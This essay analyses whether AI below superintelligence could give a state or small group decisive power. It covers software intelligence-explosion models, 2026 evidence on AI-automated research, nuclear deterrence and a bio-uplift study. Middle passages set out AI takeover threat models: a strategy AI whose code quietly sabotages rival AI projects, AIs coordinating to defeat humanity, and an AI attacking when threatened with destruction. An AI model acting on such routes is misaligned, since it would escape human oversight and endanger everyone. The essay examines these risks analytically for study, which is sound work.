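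Tom Davidson had earlier modelled a takeoff that begins while people are still doing most of the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that early AIs speed up research a little and later ones do the vast majority of it. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than one would naively expect, and the later stages take much less.

The simplest version of the mathematics comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let *A* be the level of software. It doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train a system to the same ability. Let *L* be research effort. Then

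rate of improvement in *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Lambda (λ) measures how strongly progress responds to effort. If effort rises by 1%, progress speeds up by about λ%. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *A* rises by 1% and effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls by about β%.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that effort rises in proportion to *A* because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Replacing *L* with *A* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

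growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, software grows faster as it gets better. If they are equal, it keeps growing at the same rate. If λ is smaller, the difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the extra effort, and growth slows. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance stays constant when β = 1.

Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If λ = 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 6 months, 5.2 months, 4.5 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take only about 46 months in total. No real system can double its efficiency infinitely often, so the model must fail before then. If λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The doublings take 6 months, 7.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, and the total time grows without limit.

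| Months after full automation | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.5 times the starting level | 4 times | 3.5 times |
| 24 | 38 times | 16 times | 9 times |
| 36 | 1,800 times | 64 times | 18 times |
| 42 | 137,000 times | 128 times | 25 times |

Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. That doesn't rule out the first column, because the pace depends only on the difference between λ and β. Using λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 would give the same numbers.

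After a year the three paths are still close together, so it would be hard to tell from a year of data whether an explosion had begun. The explosive path is also slower than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. The first five doublings take up half of the 46 months, so a malicious owner would have nearly two years before the software was more than 32 times as efficient as at the start. Nobody knows, though, what abilities a given gain in efficiency would bring. If the first doubling took six weeks instead of six months, the whole series would take less than a year.

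Which picture comes first therefore depends on whether λ exceeds β, how long the first doubling takes, and what AI can do before it automates all research. If a system is already useful for seizing power by then, its owner can act before research is fully automated. Karnofsky's reckless owner, who needed a head start of about a week, could succeed even in some fairly fast takeoffs.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and his co-author guess that an explosion in software alone would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They give only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

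### Does λ exceed β?

Nobody has measured either quantity in fully automated research, because it doesn't exist yet. But past growth gives a clue, because when software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the ratio of the two rates equals λ divided by β.

Cunningham and colleagues collected two estimates of yearly progress across all AI software, 3.5 times and 10 times, or 1.8 and 3.3 doublings. The total stock of AI chips grew by about 3.3 times a year, or 1.7 doublings. If research effort grew as fast as the chips did, λ/β is between 1.05 and 1.9, and progress would accelerate. A third estimate, 3 times a year, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. It gives a ratio of about 0.9, and progress would slow. This arithmetic is crude, partly because staff numbers grew more slowly than the chip stock, but the existing estimates fall on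 both sides of 1, the ratio above which progress would accelerate.

The ratio also comes from years in which companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed stock, AI researchers might do worse, because they need computing power for experiments. Even a million of them wouldn't achieve much if most were waiting to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't directly go into a released model, and 10% for final training runs. An attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power was inconclusive.

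Data could also run short, and so could human judgement if AI can't choose good research questions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to the model, because an improvement doesn't help with further research until developers have built it into a working system.

Progress might also come in a spurt and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half. After that, even large improvements to the cheaper process barely lower the total until somebody improves the other one.

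Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, goes further in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* He calls the idea that AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense", because it would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. This is a good objection to the idea of a machine improving itself in isolation, but it is less effective against the scenario at issue, in which a company supplies the chips, electricity and testing and lets AI do the research. Higher revenue can also pay for more chips, which creates another feedback loop that the simple model leaves out.

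Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could rapidly get better at "narrow" tasks whose results are easy to check, including improving its own algorithms, without a similar gain in the broader abilities that most of the economy depends on. They think such progress could plausibly extend to much of mathematics and programming. Self-improvement would then produce a system that is extraordinary at some tasks but not at others, which is closer to a limited system that people could misuse than to a superintelligence. Breaking into computers might be one of its strengths, since it is usually easy to check whether an attack has worked.

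### AI research by AI in 2026

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, but most of the published figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has since become the bottleneck, so a company that produces code much faster won't necessarily improve its models at the same rate.

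Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure research more directly. In a September 2026 post, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim too rests on OpenAI's own measurements. The company also scores its models on an internal "RSI Index", named after recursive self-improvement, which covers work such as running machine-learning experiments and finding faults in research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5.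 Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject, notes that OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or how it weights them. The score also doesn't measure whether an improved model is better at making the next improvement.

A direct test would check whether a system that has improved itself is better than its predecessor at improving another system. Huxiu describes an experiment that came fairly close, in which a system called AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions, which also did better on tasks they hadn't seen. But nobody showed that the later versions were better at improving other systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, found that some systems had improved how they produce further updates in limited settings, but that studies had not established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

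People also still choose which AI research to pursue. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

### Has progress accelerated?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how much AI would have to help AI research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They found that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helped them implied only about 9% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues saw ample evidence that this figure had been rising, and they didn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near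 future.

Anthropic reached a similarly cautious conclusion that month. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. It did think there had been some acceleration, of at least 1.5 times according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

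Newer evidence came on 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

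This contradicts the system card less than it first appears to. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is short of a doubling. But the trend was clearly upwards, and Mowshowitz writes that even METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic may be seeing something like the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

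Outsiders can't check the analysis properly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Salvaggio writes that Anthropic commissioned the report and that METR, though independent, has close ties to the industry it monitors. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies have given it access to their models. METR also criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

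In informal polls, employees gave much higher estimates, saying that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The same caution applies to the 9% figure, which also starts from what engineers report about themselves.

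Even if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast, that doesn't show that λ exceeds β. The comparison depends on whether growth would keep speeding up with human staff and computing power held fixed, and AI companies have kept adding both. A single doubling of the pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain from better tools. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view had changed several times during the investigation.

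AI self-improvement also still depends on people. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting staff, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

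The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the company's three scenarios: progress stalls, AI makes research ever more efficient while people control its direction, or AI fully takes over its own improvement. Anthropic sees itself on the second path, where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. The dangers it names on that path, authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation campaigns, are both forms of misuse.

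Later in November, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Sol met the same cybersecurity threshold but not the self-improvement one, so by OpenAI's ratings, a model can be critically capable at hacking before it is highly capable of improving AI. However, OpenAI defined the thresholds and rated the models itself, and the two scales have no common unit.

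## Can an AI short of superintelligence give its user decisive power?

An AI that excels at one dangerous task but is mediocre at AI research could still be decisive if that task is enough to win. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2016) argued that debates about fast and slow takeoff had neglected this possibility. He tentatively concluded that, to dominate the world, an AI's offensive ability in some domain must exceed humanity's ability to defend itself there. A superintelligence is assumed to meet this condition, but a lesser system might also meet it with a fairly small lead in a single domain, especially one where attack is easier than defence.

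Sotala argued that attack is often easier than defense, for reasons he took from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Defenders have to succeed every time while attackers need to succeed only once, and attackers adopt new technology faster because no bureaucracy or law slows them down. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* makes a similar point about defensive AI, which must obey the law while a hostile AI can ignore it. But Schneier also observed that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. A group can therefore succeed in many attacks without coming close to meeting Sotala's condition.

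Whether a system is decisive also depends on when someone uses it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A program could be decisive while only one government has it and nearly useless a year later, after everyone else has used similar programs to repair their defences.

How much ability an attacker needs also depends on its aims. Sotala, writing about an AI with its own goals, pointed out that it couldn't safely destroy the people who ran power stations if it needed their electricity. Human users depend on other people even more. A would-be dictator wants a country that still grows food and pays taxes, so he needs a way to defeat his opponents while sparing nearly everything else. Someone who only wants to kill needs much less ability. Sotala made an exception for an AI in immediate danger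 of destruction, which might attack even if it wasn't sure it could rebuild afterwards. A ruler about to lose a war could make the same choice.

### Domination and catastrophe

Two years later, Sotala called the abilities that a takeover requires "crucial capabilities". *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* argues that people worry about superintelligence because it would have these abilities, so they should worry equally about a system that has only these. This also answers the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions and no machine will be superior in all of them, since a machine would only have to be superior in the ones a takeover requires.

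He then lowered the bar from a decisive strategic advantage to a major one, enough to cause a catastrophe, which he defined as serious damage on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. A person of ordinary intelligence can already do that from some positions. For example, whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without an AI's help. So an AI that put a new person in that position could have catastrophic effects even if it were no smarter than a human.

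To dominate the world, a group has to get past its opponents' defences, survive their response, make the survivors obey, and hold off anyone who later builds a comparable system. A large enough attack would cause a catastrophe if only the first step succeeded. If each step had a 50% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the group would rule the world about 6% of the time and cause a catastrophe 50% of the time. Seven out of eight of those catastrophes would leave nobody in charge. These percentages are invented, but domination would be less likely than catastrophe with any realistic ones.

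Sotala added that a catastrophe could weaken the institutions people use to coordinate and plan, which might make a later AI project go even more badly wrong. A system far too weak to dominate could therefore help bring about a disaster caused by a superintelligence.

He did describe a route to domination without superintelligence. A large technology company starts to follow the advice of a strategy AI, grows more powerful, and takes increasingly questionable steps until society can no longer stop it. Meanwhile, code the AI has written quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. This AI resembles Karnofsky's adviser, except that its owner has little real control, because the advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. Power could also move to machines without any attack. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* considers a gradual path in which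 firms automate one task after another to save money, until AI runs large parts of society.

### Winning without self-improvement

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) argued that general AI could be dangerous even without rapidly improving itself. In 2017 Alex Mennen argued that whether an AI might gain decisive power before such an explosion depends on whether it first becomes sufficiently better than human researchers at designing AI or sufficiently better than humanity at achieving its goals in the world.

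Mennen saw no strong reason to expect AI to become good at designing AI before it became good at other skills. Some tasks are far easier for machines than others, and in 2017 machines were still poor at AI design. The second reason is much weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. However, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol higher at hacking than at AI research, which is a small example of the order he had in mind.

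His other condition was that an AI might be able to build a more capable successor but choose not to, because it couldn't ensure the successor would share its aims. The ambitious owner in Karnofsky's scenario had a similar motive for asking his program for weapons before letting it rewrite itself.

Mennen also thought that a win of this kind would be less secure. An AI that hadn't improved itself would exceed human ability by a smaller margin, so its attempt would be more likely to fail. People might also see the danger coming, and would have a better chance of containing it. Several AIs would probably reach similar levels at around the same time, giving them an advantage over humans but not over each other. One of his readers objected that human strategists already work with computers, and that an AI would have to be considerably superhuman to beat the combination. This objection is reasonable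 for an AI acting alone but weaker for a person using AI, who is already part of such a combination and only needs a better one than his opponents have.

The advantage might instead come from the number of AIs. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber humans, command more resources, and defeat humanity if they coordinated. If the AIs were obedient, whoever owned enough computers to run them would have that advantage.

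### An intelligence service with narrow AI

Turchin, who wrote the classification of AI catastrophes with Denkenberger, made the most detailed case that limited systems can give a decisive advantage. He assumed, pessimistically, that nobody will find a way to make a self-improving superintelligence safe and that no existing authority can stop everyone from building one. He also thought humanity needs powerful AI to protect itself from other global risks. He therefore proposed relying on narrow AI, which gets its power from large amounts of data and other resources rather than from general intelligence.

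He expected a decisive advantage of this kind to come from the secret service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the US National Security Agency (NSA) or its counterparts in the Chinese government. He thought the state would have to combine several kinds of narrow AI under one strategy, since no single program would be enough, and that only the United States and China had the money and determination to do this.

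The same program is more useful to such a state than to a company. The state already has nuclear weapons, sensors, secret data and experienced researchers, and better analysis makes all of them more effective. A secret agency can also read everything that outside researchers publish without publishing its own work. Turchin cited estimates that the NSA had around 40,000 employees and a budget of about $10 billion.

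A reader who had worked in cryptography told Turchin that experts in that field considered the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. The reader said he had no reason to believe the same about AI. Since then, private companies have built the leading models. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre described leading AI laboratories as being in hot pursuit of AGI. He said in an accompanying video that one challenge was that government wasn't developing the technology. Turchin was probably wrong about where the most capable systems would originate. But his reasons for thinking that a state could do more with them still hold, because a state could combine a company's model with weapons and data that the company doesn't have.

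Turchin expected any such lead to be temporary, perhaps lasting no more than a year. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, likewise calls the first-mover advantage in AI and cybersecurity significant but perishable. Rivals can copy or steal what the leader has. They can also form coalitions against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019) sets out this coalition objection in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before arguing against it. A temporary lead gives its holder a reason to act early, while still unsure whether the lead is large enough to be decisive.

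That uncertainty is hard to remove, because a state can measure its own abilities much better than those of its rivals. In 1947, when the United States was the only nuclear power, the Soviet Union made vague claims that the secret of the bomb was no longer a secret. Turchin gave the Allied machine that broke Germany's Enigma code as an example of an advantage that its owners could recognise. The Germans didn't switch to harder codes, as they presumably would have if they had owned a similar machine. He concluded that a state would need superiority in intelligence gathering before any other kind, so that it knew what everyone else could do. Even this evidence can mislead, because a rival who discovers that someone is reading his messages can keep using the same code to send false information.

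### The "Narrow AI Nanny"

Turchin asked whether a state could use its brief lead to prevent superintelligence altogether. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed a superintelligent "AI Nanny" that would watch over the world and block dangerous technologies, but people would first have had to solve the problem of controlling it. Turchin's "Narrow AI Nanny" would do the same job with limited systems. The state would gain an advantage it could be sure of, use it to take over the world, and set up a global surveillance system, which he called "AI Police", to find and stop unauthorised AI research and other sources of global risk. The state could then ban advanced AI permanently or develop it slowly by a safer path.

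Not every advantage would help its owner police AI development. A system that gave its owner complete knowledge of other countries' secrets could begin monitoring laboratories almost at once, but one that only planned nuclear wars would be useless for monitoring. The plan's first step also requires domination, which by Turchin's own account most of his routes would not achieve. He wrote that most of the advantages he discussed were major rather than decisive, and that smaller advantages would be riskier and more violent to use.

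He said he was describing the most logical course for a hypothetical rational actor, not recommending it, and he called the plan dangerous and possibly immoral. The plan amounts to starting a war against the whole world without the overwhelming lead that only a superintelligence could guarantee. A government that overestimated its advantage might cause a world war, and one that succeeded might become a permanent totalitarian state, too corrupt to prevent the next disaster. He also thought a state with this power would more likely use it for nationalistic or sectarian ends than to prevent superintelligence. He would have preferred all countries to set up a committee against global risks through the United Nations, but doubted they would unless a small and obvious threat frightened them into it.

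### Would nuclear deterrence prevent it?

A state that tried to police the world would face nuclear-armed rivals. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that if it attacked, the other could destroy it in a second strike. Deterrence depends on enough weapons surviving the first attack for the victim to retaliate.

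Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours whether AI could take away a state's ability to retaliate. They described three ways a rival could do this. It could destroy the state's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could prevent the state's leaders from ordering retaliation, or it could build defences good enough to stop any surviving missiles.

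The first option requires extremely high reliability. Suppose a rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Expected number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even if an AI raised the attacker's success rate from 90% to 99%, a remarkable military achievement, the chance of retaliation would still be 95%. That figure assumes the outcomes are independent, which they wouldn't be in reality. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing one might be enough to ruin the attacker. Many missiles could also survive because of a single wrong assumption about how a rival hides them.

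The attacker couldn't rehearse against the real targets either, and the defender would adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stressed that many countermeasures, such as decoys or faster-moving launchers, need no advanced AI. AI could even make deception easier. Lalwani asked whether a president would accept an AI's claim to know with complete certainty where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. A president who acted on that claim would be risking American cities on a system that nobody had tested in a real attack.

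The other two options, missile defence and attacks on command networks, look no easier. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's arsenal but definitely not Russia's. Attacks on command networks are harder to assess. He considered hacking the most plausible way for AI to help with them, but some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may contain instructions to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

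Specialists disagree about whether a nuclear attacker would need to prevent all retaliation. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be meaningless, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who took the second view might find an attack acceptable with AI far from the bottom row of the table. How much damage a government will tolerate is a political question that better AI can't settle in advance.

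To dominate the world, a state would need to disarm every rival that might use nuclear weapons to resist it, all at roughly the same time. If it attacked them one at a time, the others could expect to be next and would have a reason to disperse their weapons or strike first. Disarming several rivals is also harder than disarming one. If a state had a 74% chance of completely disarming each of two rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 55% chance of disarming both. It could leave out any country that was a reliable ally or was certain to give in, but its success would then also depend on how that country behaved in the future.

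Some analysts think a large enough lead in AI could give its user decisive power, even without superintelligence. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a successful first strike could start and finish a war between great powers within hours. The concern is older than today's AI. Two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning seventeen years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

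Someone with decisive power may choose not to use it. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' belief that the public wouldn't tolerate an attack, and to their wish not to be seen as aggressors. Mateusz, in work for the organisation Convergence Analysis, adds that the United States didn't attack North Korea in the early 2000s either. These cases are some evidence that democracies would hold back, but weaker evidence that a ruler who doesn't answer to voters would.

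Deterrence would be most fragile if AI improved faster than rivals could adapt. The United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, though never good enough for a first strike that would have prevented Soviet retaliation. AI could give a state a similar temporary advantage, and rivals might not notice if it came from better analysis of data the state already collected, whereas new missile defences take years to build and rivals can see the construction. Winter-Levy expected political and institutional delays to persist even in a fast takeoff, because governments rarely adopt a technology as quickly as engineers invent it.

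For a limited system to break deterrence, AI progress would have to outrun the countermeasures, and progress that fast might also produce a superintelligence soon afterwards. If progress is slow enough for limited systems to dominate the period, rivals have more time to protect their weapons.

### The "wonder weapon"

A new kind of weapon might bypass nuclear forces. The first of Mitre's five problems is that AGI might suddenly provide a decisive "wonder weapon". His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computers that the enemy could not retaliate with a cyberattack. His definition of AGI requires only human-level ability, so the system need not be a superintelligence. He also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could replace a million of the best programmers at the touch of a button.

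Stopping cyber retaliation would not stop nuclear retaliation. A country whose computers had all failed could still have nuclear-armed submarines at sea, and its leaders might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The cyber weapon in Mitre's example would therefore be decisive against a country with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies much sooner than against Russia or China.

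A lead in AI could also make a state rich first and militarily dominant later. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a leader that interferes with its adversaries' AI development while building economic, industrial and eventually military superiority. But that argument assumes a very large lead, and wealth alone has not been enough in the past. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes.

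Governments might take dangerous risks because they believe in a wonder weapon, even if none is possible. Mitre warned that perceptions of AGI could come to matter as much as the technology itself and lead states to act pre-emptively. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries take when they bring AI into nuclear operations. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether the greatest dangers might come from the ambiguous period before AGI.

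Analysts disagree about what a government should do. Mitre advised the US government to look for potential paths to a wonder weapon and to plan for the possibility that China would get ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. It recommends instead making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter hostile AI, so that the country could survive a rival's breakthrough. This strategy is sensible if AI leads are short-lived, because a state that survives the first months would then have a good chance of catching up.

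AI can also make nuclear war more likely without giving anybody an advantage. Daryl Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial for the Arms Control Association, argues that AI-enabled warfare leaves commanders less time to think. Under stress, they may trust an AI analysis that sounds confident but is wrong over their own judgement. Governments increasingly agree that a human must authorise any nuclear launch, but Kimball considers this insufficient because they haven't agreed on what human control means and have no way to enforce it. For example, a human who chooses from a short list of options written by an algorithm is formally in control. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to formally commit to effective human control and give up plans for prompt retaliation. The systems he worries about are already in use or close to it, and they would fall far short of Sotala's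 threshold for domination.

### Why states have the better chance

States already know how to do much of the work that a limited AI leaves undone. A state can supply the soldiers, money and officials needed to make people obey once it has a technical lead, while a dozen people with the same program would have to find them. Mitre observes that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. He treats small groups as a separate, serious problem, since AI might act as a "malicious mentor" and explain dangerous weapons to people without expertise. But he adds that people who know how to build such a weapon still have to build it, even though AI agents may help with some of the work.

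A small group has an advantage over a state in that it may have no territory to retaliate against. Threats that restrain Moscow or Beijing might not restrain people nobody can locate. This advantage is more useful to a group that wants to cause destruction than to one that wants to rule, because rulers have to live somewhere and give orders that people can trace back to them. A group that captured a state's arsenal would gain much of the state's power, but it would also become a target.

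States have a better chance of dominating the world than small groups, but still a poor one. Mateusz points to the American defeats in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but did not get the governments it wanted. He argues that an AI able to wreck civilisation might still be unable to change the world order reliably in one side's favour. As the table illustrates, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each weapon could expect about 30 to survive, too many for the attacker to control what happens next and more than enough to kill millions of people.

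## Could a small group use AI to gain access to weapons?

Unlike a government, a dozen people with a capable AI system have no arsenal, so they would first have to get control of weapons. Accounts of how people could misuse AI to seize power tend to skim over this step, although it may be the hardest.

A small group could gain access to weapons by taking over those a state already has, making new ones, or gaining command of forces in which machines do much of the work of soldiers. The obstacles differ so much that evidence about one kind of access is a poor guide to the others. For example, the failure rate of beginners at a task in a biology laboratory doesn't indicate how secure a nuclear command network is.

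### Taking over existing weapons

Nuclear weapons matter most here because a group that controlled even a few could threaten almost any government. States generally keep the most sensitive systems separate from public networks, guard the weapons, and rely on authorised people to give, check and carry out an order. OpenAI rates its latest models as critically capable at hacking, but a group that used AI to break into a computer would still have to get past guards and officers who might refuse an order they doubted.

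It also matters whether the attacker wants to stop a launch or cause one. When Winter-Levy called hacking the most plausible way for AI to help against a command network, he was discussing a state that wanted to prevent retaliation, which it could do by making the network fail. An outsider who wanted to use the weapons would need the network's equipment and staff to carry out his orders as if he were the rightful commander. A network could therefore be fairly easy to disrupt and still very hard to take over.

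This may change as governments add more software, including AI, to old systems. In September 2026 Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering work related to nuclear weapons, such as intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support. Commercial firms develop most of this technology outside direct government control. According to Williams, frontier model developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

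Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new kind of fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before relying on it. She thinks AI may invalidate all of these assumptions. If she is right, a clean review from before an AI upgrade is little evidence that the upgraded system is safe.

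"Unauthorised use" would include use by an outsider, but most of Williams's argument concerns governments and their own machines. Like Kimball, she doubts that people have much real control when they must rely on AI's assessments to keep up. A war that began this way would be a catastrophe, but it would not give a small group control of any weapons. Her argument is a good reason to hold the reviews, but it does little to show that outsiders are likely to capture an arsenal.

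Other specialists describe slower change. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the US Department of Defense's adoption of AI. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, including using AI to help protect command and communications systems from cyberattacks, which could make it harder for an outsider to break into them.

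The two accounts can be reconciled, because AI can spread through the systems that inform nuclear decisions while the launch systems themselves change slowly. The specialists differ in how urgent they make the problem sound. Williams calls AI's potential role in nuclear operations an emerging reality, while Scharre and Depp treat it as one concern among many. Neither estimates how likely an outsider is to succeed, and governments have good reasons not to publish the evidence that such an estimate would need.

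Scharre and Depp also saw modest progress towards agreement on human control. In November 2024, China and the United States declared that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. The declaration doesn't bind outsiders, but it could still help against them indirectly, because anyone who breaks into a system that requires a human decision still has to deal with that human.

### Making new weapons

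A group that makes its own weapon doesn't have to get past guards, but for a chemical or biological weapon it needs materials and hands-on skill. Part of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A language model works mainly with text, so even one that answers expert questions correctly may be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory.

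Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

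The participants worked on their own for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
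|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Success at a typical task, estimated afterwards from all the data | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was one person. With numbers this small, the interval is wide enough to include AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

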